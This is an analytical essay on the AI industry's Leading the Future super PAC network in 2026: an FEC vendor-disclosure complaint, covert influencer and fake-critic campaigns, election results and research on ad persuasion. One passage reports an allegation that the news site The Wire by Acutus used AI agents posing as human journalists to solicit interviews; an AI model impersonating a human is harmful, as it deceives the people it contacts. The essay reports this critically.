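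The FEC opens an investigation if it finds "reason to believe" that someone broke the law. At this stage, Campaign Legal Center needs only enough evidence to justify looking further, not proof of a violation, and the record seems strong enough for that. Investigators could ask for the contracts, the bank records and the owners' names, which would settle most of what outsiders can only guess at.

### Why the FEC might dismiss it

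The strongest precedent against the complaint is MUR 7784 ("matter under review"), a case Campaign Legal Center brought in July 2020. Between 2018 and 2020, two of Donald Trump's campaign committees paid about $774 million to American Made Media Consultants, a company that bought ads and hired suppliers for them. The FEC's own lawyers recommended finding reason to believe that the committees had misreported the payments.

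The complaint failed because the FEC needs four votes to proceed and the commissioners split 3–3 in May 2022. Shana Broussard, Steven Walther and Ellen Weintraub voted to proceed, and Allen Dickerson, Sean Cooksey and James "Trey" Trainor voted against.

In *Statement of Reasons*, Dickerson, Cooksey and Trainor argued that a committee has to name a subcontractor only if its vendor was a "mere conduit", meaning that the committee told the vendor to pass money to someone who had no part in the vendor's own work. They read the Mondale opinion as permitting one arrangement on its particular facts, rather than setting three conditions that every vendor must meet. On that reading, a committee may not have to name a vendor's subcontractors even if the vendor fails all three conditions.

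The FEC's past enforcement cases fit the conduit rule fairly well. In the 1990s, Senate candidate Woody Jenkins hired a phone-bank company connected to the white supremacist David Duke and paid it through his media firm to keep the phone-bank company's name out of his reports. Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign paid an Iowa state senator through one of its vendors because the campaign believed state rules barred him from taking the money. In both cases, investigators could identify the hidden recipient and show that the vendor had nothing to do with the work. Campaign Legal Center has not identified any hidden recipient of money paid to Lantern or Summit Ridge.

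A third case helps Campaign Legal Center more. The FEC found probable cause against the campaign of Steve Stockman, a Texas congressman, which had paid suppliers through a consultancy that worked largely for him. One of the consultancy's two principals was also a campaign official, and the consultancy operated from campaign headquarters. The commission decided that the consultancy and the campaign were not separate enough to qualify for the Mondale exception, which suggests that the exception has conditions. Dickerson and colleagues answer that the case predates the FEC's clear statement of the conduit rule, and that the consultancy was not an independent legal entity.

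They also point to a long record of similar arrangements. Ronald Reagan's 1984 campaign bought its ads through the Tuesday Team, a company that existed only for that election and had two clients. Bill Clinton's 1996 campaign used a company that its own consultants had set up. The FEC did not object to either. CREW, a group that investigates government ethics, reports in *FEC should close campaign expenditure transparency loopholes* that more than 570 campaigns in 2020 each directed over half their spending to a single vendor. CREW uses the figure to show how badly the rule works, but it also means that what Leading the Future's affiliates did was common.

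The new complaint is weaker than the Trump one in some ways and stronger in others. The Trump committees admitted that the company's president also worked for the campaign, while nobody has shown that Lantern or Summit Ridge shared staff with the super PACs. But the new complaint relies on FEC filings and corporate records, whereas Dickerson and colleagues objected that the earlier case relied on news reports with anonymous sources, which they called "enforcement-by-rumor". The Trump committees also answered with sworn statements and a contract showing that their vendor managed suppliers.

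The network does not seem to have answered the complaint publicly. The FEC keeps responses confidential while a case is open, so Lantern and Summit Ridge may have similar contracts that outsiders can't see. The conduit rule would probably protect them if they have such contracts and if they chose and supervised the firms that did the work, but probably not if Think Big's staff hired the pollsters and Lantern only sent the checks.

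### The state of the case

The FEC could not have ruled on the complaint in 2026. It needs at least four of its six seats filled to approve enforcement, and it lost that quorum in the spring of 2025, about a year before Campaign Legal Center filed. Two Democrats, Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum, remained. Staff still published filings and flagged missing data, but nobody could open an investigation (Greenwood, 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*).

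The Senate was due to vote on December 7 on two Republican nominees to the FEC, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, and Greenwood expected it to confirm them. The FEC would then have four members, enough for a quorum, but it could open an investigation only by a unanimous vote. Broussard voted to proceed against the Trump committees in 2022. If either Republican agreed with Dickerson and colleagues, the new complaint would fail.

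It would also have to wait behind other cases. The FEC had a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters, and about a third were close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. The first payments to Lantern and Summit Ridge were made in December 2025 and would not reach that limit until December 2030, so the FEC has good reason to take the older cases first.

If the commissioners dismiss the complaint, Campaign Legal Center may have trouble getting a court to review their decision. It sued over the Trump case and lost, first in the district court and then, in January 2024, before a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington. According to the FEC (2024), the panel held that courts can't review an agency's "prosecutorial discretion", its freedom to decide which cases are worth pursuing. Dickerson and colleagues had invoked that discretion alongside their legal arguments.

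Weintraub (2022), in *Supplemental Statement of Reasons*, had objected that the commissioners who invoked discretion had no right to do so. A motion to dismiss the case on grounds of discretion had failed 3–3 minutes before the commission voted to close the file (FEC, *Certification for MUR 7784*, 2022). Weintraub argued that each of the commissioners' reasons was a judgment about the facts or the law, which courts are supposed to check. One reason was that the investigation would cost too much. She thought this depended on their view that the evidence was poor, but investigating more than $700 million in payments would have been expensive however good the evidence was.

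The appeals court may still change the rule. On October 15, 2024, it put Campaign Legal Center's appeal on hold, according to End Citizens United (2024), a political committee with a similar case. That same day, the full court threw out a panel decision against End Citizens United and agreed to rehear its case. The FEC (2024) listed the argument for February 25, 2025. In May 2026, Campaign Legal Center still described its litigation as ongoing. A ruling for End Citizens United could make it much harder for three commissioners to end a case without a court reviewing their reasons.

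### American Mission Florida

Leading the Future's federal report lists its $3 million payment to American Mission Florida in March, but not what American Mission Florida bought. That committee's spending is recorded in Florida's campaign finance database. Campaign Legal Center searched the database in April and found that Leading the Future was the committee's only donor and Summit Ridge was its only payee apart from a bank. Like the federal record, the state record doesn't show where the money went after Summit Ridge.

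The committee supported Representative Byron Donalds for governor. A governor can sign or veto state AI laws, so the office matters to a network that wants fewer of them. In April, the news site Florida Politics reported a poll that had Donalds up 14 points in the Tampa Bay area and 7 points in the Panhandle, and linked these gains to where the committee had concentrated its ads. This is weak evidence that the ads worked, because a candidate's own campaign and other supporters often advertise in the same places at the same time, and results from small regional samples vary a good deal from one poll to the next.

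### Build American AI's influencers and fake critics

The nonprofit Build American AI discloses much less than the Florida committee. The $500,000 it received from Leading the Future is 1 percent of the $50 million it later said it had in the bank, and the public can't see who gave the rest or whom the nonprofit pays. Reporters and watchdog groups have had to uncover its campaigns one at a time.

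Wired reported on May 1 that the nonprofit was paying social media influencers to promote the American AI industry and present Chinese AI as a threat. Campaign Legal Center quotes the article's description of "a coordinated influence campaign" that began with lifestyle influencers, whose followers don't normally come to them for technology policy. The campaign avoided technical questions about how good or safe AI systems are. The Wired article documents who paid and what message they wanted, but it is less clear how many people saw the posts or changed their minds.

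Leading the Future had openly made the China argument since its launch. The influencers were friendlier and less obvious messengers for it. Nathan Leamer, who runs the nonprofit, had told Politico in January that he thought messages about reviving American manufacturing and giving consumers useful tools would be more effective.

In June, The Midas Project, a watchdog group that follows AI companies, reported on fake social media accounts connected to Build American AI. One of them, @JonathanDoomer, posed as a critic of AI and posted pro-China and anti-innovation opinions, as well as memes encouraging violence to stop the technology. Politico later called the account a "strawman" for the arguments that Leading the Future believed its opponents were making.

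Build American AI answered that the accounts were not a "core part" of its strategy, which comes close to confirming the connection. The purpose of the account has to be inferred, but it was probably to make real critics look dangerous, since a pro-AI group has few other good reasons to pose as a violent opponent of AI. I think this is the most serious of the press findings, because the account misrepresented people who were debating honestly.

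The evidence about The Wire by Acutus, an automated news site, is harder to judge. In April, a Model Republic investigation linked the site to Leading the Future and alleged that the site used AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to pose as human journalists and ask people for interviews. The technology site Tom's Hardware counted nearly 100 articles containing real quotations gathered by fake writers.

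Model Republic found that the site's articles closely matched Leading the Future's goals on deregulation and attacked researchers and advocates who were wary of rapid AI development. That overlap alone would not show that the network paid for or controlled the site, since an independent publisher could hold the same views. Federal filings can't settle the question either. The complaint's payment lists for the two super PACs don't mention Acutus, but they cover only Lantern and Summit Ridge and would not include a payment from Build American AI.

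### Proposals for fuller disclosure

A rule requiring super PACs to disclose their subcontractors would do the most to fill the gap in their reports. Campaign Legal Center petitioned the FEC for one in 2021, and CREW also wants the commission to close the loophole that the Mondale opinion opened. Under such a rule, Think Big would have had to name the firms that conducted its polls and placed its ads.

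Dickerson and colleagues also used the petition against Campaign Legal Center, citing it as a sign that the law does not now require this kind of reporting, since otherwise nobody would need to ask for it. Campaign Legal Center replies that it wants to extend the rule to new situations, and that existing law covers companies that act as extensions of a committee. The reply is consistent, but a clear written rule would help even if Campaign Legal Center is right, because the commissioners have disagreed about the current rule for years.

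Issue One's *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months* (2026) calls on Congress to make political advertisers name their donors before election day and to apply the same rules to digital ads as to television ads. Earlier disclosure would limit what Matt Sledge calls "pop-up super PACs" in The Intercept's *AIPAC, AI, Crypto and Gambling Are Hiding Their Big Election Spends* (2026). These groups appear late and take money from other super PACs, so voters learn the source only after the race. In Sledge's example, a new group in Chicago received $1 million from another new group, which had money from the super PAC of AIPAC, a pro-Israel organization. Building the Future's late start had a similar effect in South Carolina, whether or not the network intended it.

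Sledge also says campaigns and political groups should at least have to disclose when they pay influencers. Such a rule would cover Build American AI's campaign only if it applied to messages about policy as well as candidates.

Broader disclosure rules would have drawbacks. Opponents of donor disclosure argue that it exposes people to harassment and discourages them from supporting unpopular causes. AI is now unpopular enough for that concern to apply, and some consultants might refuse to work for the network if their names became public. The concern is weaker for vendors, though, because the law already requires committees to name the firms they pay directly.

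## How the backed candidates fared in November

As many as nine in ten of the candidates that Leading the Future's network supported won their elections. But four of its five candidates in close November races lost, including Darline Graham in South Carolina, on whom it had spent the most. All four were Republicans, in a year when Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. They might well have lost without any AI money on either side.

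### Counting wins and counting dollars

The network reported spending to support about 49 federal candidates. One of them, Senator Lindsey Graham, died in July. At least five of the other 48 lost:

| Candidate | Race | Network's support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham (R) | South Carolina, Senate | $5.2 million | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Jesse Jackson Jr. (D) | Illinois, House district 2 | $1.4 million | Lost the primary |
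| Aaron Flint (R) | Montana, House district 1 | $590,000 | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| Jay Feely (R) | Arizona, House district 1 | at least $556,000 | Lost |
| Laurie Buckhout (R) | North Carolina, House district 1 | $509,000 | Lost, 46.8% to 50.1% |

The vote shares come from *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), published the morning after the election, so the final percentages may differ slightly. Gage lists Feely among the losers. American Mission's filings use Feely's legal name, Thomas.

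If all its other candidates won, the network's record was 43 out of 48, or 90 percent. The actual figure could be lower, because Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats and some of the network's lesser-known Republicans may have lost too. A CNBC article reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu gave a similar record for the primaries. Of 28 candidates, 25 had won, two had not yet faced voters and only Jackson had lost.

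A count like this gives Graham's $5.2 million the same weight as $260,000 for a House member who was certain to win. The record looks worse when weighted by dollars, and very bad in close races:

| Method | Share that won |
|---|---|
| Candidates supported | at most 90% |
| All dollars, including those against Alex Bores | at most 78% |
| Dollars supporting candidates | at most 72% |
| General election dollars only | roughly 50 to 60% |
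| Candidates in close November races | 1 of 5 |
| Dollars for those five candidates | about 4% |

The 78 percent figure includes the $8.2 million spent against Bores as a success because he lost his primary. Trackers normally count opposition spending this way. For example, the "Goal achieved?" column on Citation Needed's AI page records whether a supported candidate won or an opposed one lost, whatever the reason.

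The general election figure is less precise. The network spent about $10 million on those races, according to a Wired report that Stan cites, and between $4 million and $5.2 million of that supported Graham.

Writers disagree about how many close races the network entered. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts only South Carolina. Gage adds Flint and Buckhout and says the network lost every competitive general election race it entered. The counts probably differ because the network spent on Flint and Buckhout mainly in their primaries. Feely's case is similar, so if Flint and Buckhout count, he should too.

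The same is true of Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat for whom Think Big spent about $260,000. Gage mentions his win separately from the competitive races, but he won by only 51.5 to 46.4 percent, a smaller margin than Flint lost by. Counting all five seems fairest, since the point of helping someone win a primary is to get them into Congress.

### Two trackers and their definitions

The most quoted figures on the election, from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), combine crypto and AI money. By the morning after the vote, news organizations had called twelve competitive races in which the two industries' super PACs had spent money. The side the super PACs backed lost nine of them. Across all twelve, the super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

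White's *Election results* defines a competitive race as one that forecasters rate a toss-up or leaning toward one party. She scores races rated likely or solid separately, because a group can easily raise its win rate by giving to near-certain winners.

The Leading the Future network spent about $4.6 million of the $103 million in those twelve races, and only in two of them, South Carolina and Buckhout's race in North Carolina. Crypto groups spent $64 million on the Ohio Senate race, more than four-fifths of the losing total, so the "nine of twelve" figure mostly reflects how crypto spending fared. In Maine, Michigan, Iowa and Kansas, the AI money for losing Republicans came from Alliance for a Better Future, a separate conservative group.

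*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates competitive races from safe ones to challenge a claim by Fairshake, the crypto super PAC, that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its money had backed losers. White's method is still useful for judging Leading the Future's network, which also did better in safe races than in close ones, and did worse than Fairshake in the close ones.

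PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026) calculates how much of each group's spending in decided races supported the winner or opposed the loser, without using race ratings. Using filings through November 13, it found that 44 percent of all outside money in the general election and 54 percent in the primaries did so. By this standard, the network's 50 to 60 percent in the general election is a little above average. But the network put much of its money into safe seats, while party groups concentrate on close ones, so the comparison makes the network look more successful than it was.

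The PaidForPolitics measure also depends heavily on party in a year like 2026. The main super PACs for Senate and House Republicans scored 3 and 4 percent, while their Democratic counterparts scored 100 and 91 percent. Ad quality alone surely does not explain a gap that large.

### South Carolina

The network's largest spending on a candidate came in the race for Lindsey Graham's Senate seat. Graham died on July 11 while running for a fifth term, and Governor Henry McMaster quickly appointed the senator's sister, then known as Darline Nordone, to replace him. Graham had raised her after their parents died and had become her legal guardian, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Many Republicans expected her to be a caretaker until Trump surprised them by endorsing her for a full term, NOTUS reported.

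Darline Graham had worked in state agencies but had no experience in national politics. News From The States' *Darline Graham’s inherited Senate seat revives the ‘widow’s mandate’* (2026) reports that she came first in a ten-candidate Republican primary on August 11, with nearly 33 percent of the vote, and beat Representative Ralph Norman by 5 points in a runoff two weeks later. Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc., spent nearly $830,000 on calls and text messages for her the day before the runoff (OPB's *Darline Graham wins South Carolina GOP nomination* (2026)).

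In a debate before the runoff, Graham said she was "not that informed on national security" and didn't know much about relations with China or Taiwan, according to Qnotes. That makes her an odd choice for a network that has argued since its launch that America needs light AI regulation to stay ahead of China. The network probably cared more that she was likely to become a senator than whether she could argue its case.

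Axios' *Darline Graham wins South Carolina GOP Senate runoff* (2026) called Graham heavily favored and noted that Democrats had not won a Senate race in the state since 1998. Supporting her in August fit the network's habit of backing candidates who were going to win anyway. By late October the race was competitive, and the network roughly doubled its general election spending on her in the final week or so.

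Press reports differ on the total for that support. Gage cites $3.2 million from Transformer's tracker. White put the AI money for Graham at nearly $4.1 million the day after the election, and Sataua at $4.8 million. The latest count is $5.2 million. Late spending notices probably explain part of the difference, and some sources may leave out what the network spent before the runoff.

Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, is a pediatrician who campaigned on health care, affordability and corruption, according to CBS News' *Annie Andrews wins South Carolina 2026 Senate election, flipping seat for Democrats* (2026). Andrews also attacked Graham over the AI industry's support, calling her "Data Center Darline". Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, suggests the nickname might not have hurt two years earlier, when data centers still sounded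 like economic development. By September 2026, more than three-quarters of Americans told CNN's pollsters they had fears or concerns about AI's growth.

Andrews won by 4.4 points. Trump had carried South Carolina by 17.9 points in 2024, and Lindsey Graham had won by 10.3 in 2020 (Silverman and Frank, 2026, *Annie Andrews Beats Darline Graham, Delivering South Carolina Shock*). The margin moved toward the Democrats by about 22 points from the 2024 race and 15 from the 2020 race.

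The nickname may have lost Graham votes, and support from a super PAC that promotes data centers made it easy to use. But her inexperience and the national swing each explain the result at least as well. Yglesias (2026) notes in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* that the country voted a little over four points more Democratic than public information had suggested. Andrews's lead was about the same size, so South Carolina might have been close to a tie if the election had gone as pollsters expected.

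Rating changes during a campaign also complicate the split between safe and competitive seats. Graham's race looked safe when the network first spent money on her but counted as competitive by the time she lost. A group can therefore have a poor record in close races without having set out to enter any.

### A Democratic wave

According to Hashim, Democrats were on course the morning after the election for as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats, by some measures their best result since Watergate. Half of the network's money had supported Republicans, and after July the share was nearly three-quarters.

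Party predicts the results in close races well. The network's four Republicans in such races lost, and its one Democrat won. Much the same thing happened to the rival Public First network. Gage's account of Public First's general election candidates can be sorted by party:

| | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (California) | None |
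| Republicans | Pete Ricketts (Nebraska) | Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida) |

The Republicans backed by Public First did not do noticeably better than those backed by Leading the Future, which suggests that voters were not mainly punishing the AI industry. The numbers are too small, though, to rule out a modest difference.

Florida's 25th district offers the most direct comparison, since the two networks supported opposing candidates there. Public First's Republican arm spent about $857,000 on Singer, more than three times what Think Big spent on Moskowitz. Moskowitz, the Democrat with industry support, beat Singer, the Republican supported by the safety side. This result fits the party explanation and contradicts the idea that industry money guaranteed defeat.

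The national swing toward Democrats doesn't explain every result. Jimmy Gomez, a House Democrat from Los Angeles whom Leading the Future had endorsed, lost his seat after Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC backed by tech workers, spent against him. But many things besides AI could have decided that race.

Guardrails Alliance opposed five general election candidates, and all five lost. Four of them, Gomez, Flint, Feely and Buckhout, had Leading the Future's money or endorsement. Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against Buckhout in the general election, more than Leading the Future's network had spent to get her nominated. Gage warns against reading too much into this record, since most of the five were Republicans in a wave year.

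A better test would compare each backed Republican with other Republicans in similar districts, because a win-loss record can't show whether AI money hurt a candidate. If Flint and Buckhout lost more ground than those other Republicans, the money might have hurt them.

### Public First by the same measures

Public First's candidates lost few primaries, but more than half of the group's money went to races they lost. When CNBC made its tally, the group had backed candidates in 11 races and only Bores had lost. About $13 million of the $26.4 million that its super PACs reported for the whole election went to his race. Adding the money for Singer and Marques brings the losing total to about $15 million, so at most 44 percent went to the winning side.

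Leading the Future's equivalent figure is 78 percent, which is higher than Public First's only because of that one New York primary. Without that race, Public First's figure is at most about 86 percent, compared with 72 percent for Leading the Future. Public First's figure would be lower if it included the money for De La Cruz and Mealer.

In the general election races that Gage names, Public First's candidates won five of nine, while Leading the Future's won one of five close races. The lists aren't quite equivalent, because Public First's includes Wiener, who ran in heavily Democratic San Francisco. Public First also spent about $600,000 opposing Gabe Evans, the Colorado Republican whom Rutinel beat. Evans's defeat counts as a success under the same rule that credits Leading the Future with Bores's defeat.

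### What each side claimed

After the vote, Leading the Future said it was "committed to a multi-cycle effort" and that 2028 would "show who actually cares", according to Gage. It had told Axios in July that it was building a "deep bench" of like-minded candidates.

If the goal is to have many allies in Congress, the safe-seat wins are successes. The network spent $1.1 million supporting Ritchie Torres, for example, who will be in a House majority that writes AI legislation. But an incumbent in a safe seat can accept the help and vote however they like, so the claim would be stronger with evidence that these members needed the money to win or agreed with the network because of it.

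Before the election, industry-backed groups had argued instead that AI wasn't unpopular enough to shift votes and that safety groups were preparing to claim credit for other people's wins, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The first claim has some support. In a New York Times/Siena poll that let voters answer in their own words, fewer than 0.5 percent named AI or data centers as their most important issue. But in an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. The two results are compatible because people can care about an issue without putting it first.

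Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", Stan reported. That overstates what the candidate races showed, because most of Public First's own Republicans also lost. The claim is more accurate for data centers, where voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Those votes were directly about the issue, unlike a choice between Graham and Andrews.

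### AI legislation in the new Congress

The election's main connection to AI is its effect on future law, since Democrats will now have much more control over what any federal AI framework contains. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. He expects that bill to override fewer state laws than the FRONTIER Act, proposed by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan.

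In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that voters backed guardrails in the midterms and that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. Her claim about voters is open to the same objection as Public First's, since few people chose a member of Congress mainly because of AI. But a majority can act on its priorities even if they aren't why it won.

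Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so with 56 seats Democrats would need only four Republicans. They would also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. An override would take 11 Republican senators and, with Democrats holding 261 House seats, 29 Republican representatives. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a bill he would have rejected a year earlier, because the defeat could lead him to replace his advisers and AI companies are softening their opposition to regulation. That is possible, but a bill in the first few months of the year seems optimistic. If Trump and Congress can't agree, state laws will stay in force, which Leading the Future was founded to prevent.

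Hashim also argues that members of Congress will fear industry super PACs less after South Carolina. The loss probably damaged the network's reputation, but it is weaker evidence about the network's ability to punish opponents, because the network was trying to help Graham. The only candidate it seriously attacked in 2026 was Bores, and he lost. A member worried about becoming the next target would learn more from his race than from Graham's.

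Hashim expects new Democratic governors in Georgia and Texas to restrict data center construction. The network's data center campaign had presented both states as models, so its work on the 2027 legislative sessions may be harder there.

### The remaining money

Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million, according to Stan, and says it will stay in politics through 2028. The remaining money is a little more than half of what its network spent on federal candidates in 2026, so it would need new donations to run another campaign of the same size.

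Some of its founders may not want to pay for another round. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. Altman doesn't control the network, but OpenAI's president, one of its main donors, has reportedly backed away. That leaves Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who could replace everything the network spent in 2026 with two more gifts like their earlier ones.

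## Whether spending of this kind changes votes

Spending like Leading the Future's probably changes some votes, but only enough to decide close races. In House races, a lead of 100 television airings shifts the result by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Mail, phone calls and home visits in the last two months before a general election change almost no votes. Voters are easier to persuade in primaries, where the network spent most of its money, but there is less evidence about those races.

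The network's win rate can't measure whether its spending changed votes, because it mostly backed candidates who were likely to win anyway. A low win rate wouldn't prove that the spending failed either, since groups often rush money to candidates in trouble, who can lose even when the ads gain them votes. Kenkel and Meisels, who study congressional campaign spending, also point out that one side's spending may prompt the other to spend more, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of either.

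Researchers have two main ways around the problem. They can randomly choose which voters receive a message, or compare similar voters who were exposed to different amounts of advertising because of where they live.

### Contact close to a general election

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new studies run by Working America, a canvassing organization. In most of the new studies, voters first filled out a long online survey with no obvious link to a campaign. Canvassers then visited them with either a message about a candidate or an unrelated one. Later surveys compared the voters in each group who had answered the door, so that differences between people who talk to canvassers and people who don't would not be mistaken for persuasion.

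Campaign contact within two months of a general election had an average effect close to zero. Kalla and Broockman's best guess from the earlier experiments was that contact persuades about 1 voter in 800, and their most optimistic estimate was 1 in 175. With the new studies included, visits and phone calls moved support by an average of 0.58 points (95 percent confidence interval −0.50 to 1.66), and mail, television and online ads moved it by 0.28 points (−0.27 to 0.83).

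Their explanation is that by the fall most voters know each candidate's party and have already heard the arguments they care about. Earlier messages can work, but the effect fades. The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work* notes that no candidate will stop advertising to test whether ads work. Rick Perry's campaign for governor of Texas, however, took part in a television experiment. Its ads raised his support by about 5 points many months before the election, but the gain vanished within a week. The same advertising had no detectable effect closer to the vote.

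The network's American Mission, for example, spent about $253,000 on Kevin Hern's general election campaign in early July, and any voters those ads won over had probably switched back by November.

Digital ads, which the network bought in large packages, have done no better in a similar test. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran a randomized field experiment with ads that people saw more than 1.1 million times. They measured Democratic vote share in each precinct, so the result did not depend on survey answers. The effect was small, and the estimate was fairly precise.

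Kalla and Broockman did find signs of persuasion where a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the other side worked hard to identify voters who would object to those positions. If that exception applies to AI, it may help the industry's opponents more than the industry.

### What one more ad does

Survey experiments can test many more ads because they don't require changes to a real campaign. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments that tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential race on 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks between March and November, a representative sample of Americans watched one or two campaign ads or, as a placebo, a car insurance ad. They then rated the candidates and said how they planned to vote.

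On average, an ad moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones, and super PAC ads worked no better than candidates' own. The effects differed little between the primaries and the general election.

The evidence that ads all work about equally well is slightly weaker than it appeared in the article. *Errata*, a later note on the article, lists eight mistakes, none of which changes a conclusion. One is a p-value given as 0.96 instead of 0.0961, in a test of whether effects on vote choice were the same across groups of viewers. The corrected value still falls short of the usual standard for a real difference, but not by much.

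The experiments measured reactions right after viewing, when an ad should have its greatest effect. But they tested only one extra ad in a campaign that had already aired hundreds of thousands, and the candidates were two of the most famous people in the country. A House race with an unknown candidate differs in both the number of ads already aired and how well voters know the candidate.

### Television and less familiar candidates

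Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022), in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, studied more than 4,500 general election races from 2000 to 2018, including 3,859 for the House. They measured the effect of the difference between the two parties' broadcast airings in the last two months of the campaign, both by following changes within each county over time and by comparing neighboring counties in the same state but different television markets, where similar voters saw different numbers of ads.

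These are the changes in a party's share of the two-party vote for each 100-airing advantage, in percentage points:

| Office | All counties | Neighboring counties |
|---|---|---|
| President | 0.027 | 0.018 |
| Senate | 0.055 | 0.038 |
| Governor | 0.087 | 0.055 |
| House | 0.091 | 0.084 |
| State attorney general | 0.260 | 0.192 |
| State treasurer | 0.337 | 0.352 |

Ads matter more in less prominent races because voters know less about the candidates. In surveys from 2006 to 2018, 47 percent of respondents could not say how liberal or conservative their House candidates were, compared with 15 percent for presidential candidates. The ads seem to work mainly by persuading voters, since Sides and colleagues found little sign that they affected which party's supporters turned out. Summer ads had no effect on the result.

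These results are compatible with Kalla and Broockman's, though they look more favorable to advertising. A 300-airing advantage in a House race would gain a candidate about a quarter of a point, and most field experiments are far too small to distinguish that from zero.

The Senate figures also suggest that the network could not have prevented Darline Graham's loss. She lost by 4.4 points, so about 2.2 percent of voters would have had to switch to her. To persuade that many, her side would have had to air roughly 4,000 to 5,800 more ads than her opponent's in every television market in South Carolina. In the Senate races that Sides and colleagues studied, each side aired about 1,700 ads in an average county over the last two months.

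Advertising can be worth the money even when its effect is small. Sides and colleagues estimate that winning a vote through advertising costs about $200 in Senate races and $125 in races for governor, at 2016 ad prices. At $200 a vote, a $2 million spending advantage would bring in about 10,000 votes, enough to change the winner in several recent Senate races.

### Why primaries may be different

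Primary voters can't choose by party label, since all the candidates belong to the same party. In their most striking result, Kalla and Broockman found that canvassing six weeks before the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia raised support for the endorsed candidate by about 11 points. In the last week of the campaign the estimate was still 9 points, but it was too uncertain to rule out zero.

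That effect was nearly three times the average of around 4 points in other primary experiments. The average comes from only a handful of studies, and its margin of error includes zero. The Philadelphia result also came from doorstep conversations, while Leading the Future's network mostly paid for ads, mail and text messages.

Bird and Peress (2025), in *Estimating the persuasive effects of advertising in presidential primary elections*, found smaller effects with a different method. Presidential candidates advertise in states that are about to vote, but television markets cross state lines, so some ads reach people whose own primary is weeks away. Because the ads weren't aimed at those people, their reactions are a fairer test of whether ads persuade. Using surveys of more than 800,000 people from 2000 to 2016, they found that primary ads moved votes about as much as ads do in general elections.

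The effect could be larger in House primaries, where most candidates get far less news coverage than presidential candidates do. These studies can't provide an estimate, though, because Sides and colleagues left primary ads out of their data, and Bird and Peress did not study Congress.

Bird and Peress also found that attacks hurt only candidates who were already polling well. Candidates with low support typically gained when a rival attacked them, apparently because the attack made them look like serious contenders. If the same holds for super PACs in a House primary, the attack on Alex Bores may have helped him while he was in single digits and hurt him once he was near the top. His allies' claims that the attack backfired and that it beat him could then both be partly right.

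### An illustrative House primary

Suppose two candidates compete in a primary in which 60,000 people vote, and a super PAC gives one of them 1,000 more broadcast airings than the other. This example is hypothetical and borrows the House effect that Sides and colleagues measured in general elections:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Advertising advantage | 1,000 airings |
| Effect per 100 airings | 0.084 to 0.091 points |
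| Change in vote share | 0.84 to 0.91 points |
| Votes gained (60,000 × change in share) | 504 to 546 |
| Change in the margin | 1,008 to 1,092 votes |

Each vote gained is also one the opponent loses, so it changes the margin by two. The ads would therefore decide the primary only if the candidates were otherwise within about 1,100 votes of each other. An advantage of 1,000 airings is also large, about the difference between an exceptionally bad and an exceptionally good balance of ads in a House general election.

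By the same arithmetic, Bores would have needed about 3,000 more airings to win, counting only the votes for him and Micah Lasher. Total spending for and against him was nearly even, so neither side probably had an advantage that large.

Effects in primaries may be larger than the example assumes. If mail reached half of the 60,000 voters and had the 4-point average effect that Kalla and Broockman found in primaries, the candidate would gain 1,200 votes and the margin would change by 2,400. That estimate is probably too high for mail, since the average includes personal contact.

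Low turnout also makes broadcast ads less efficient. If a quarter as many people vote, the same percentage effect yields a quarter as many votes, so each added vote costs four times as much. Mail and texts avoid this problem because a campaign can limit them to likely primary voters.

The example also assumes that nobody answers the ads. *The Equilibrium Effects of Campaign Finance Deregulation on US Elections* (Cox 2024) models congressional elections in which candidates, parties and super PACs all react to one another. It found that super PACs on the two sides largely cancel each other out, with a slight advantage for Republicans. The effects became lopsided in a simulation that banned super PACs for only one party. Leading the Future's money should therefore have mattered most in primaries that other groups ignored, and least in New York.

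### What voters tell pollsters about AI

Polls show that most Americans want AI regulated, which is a reason to doubt that an industry group's support helps a candidate. In an April 2025 poll by Noble Predictive Insights for the news outlet The Center Square, 64 percent of registered voters said the government should regulate AI, according to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026). In battleground Senate races, 55 percent of voters were more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its growth, while 19 percent were more excited, according to the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026). The institute favors AI safeguards, which may have influenced its choice of questions.

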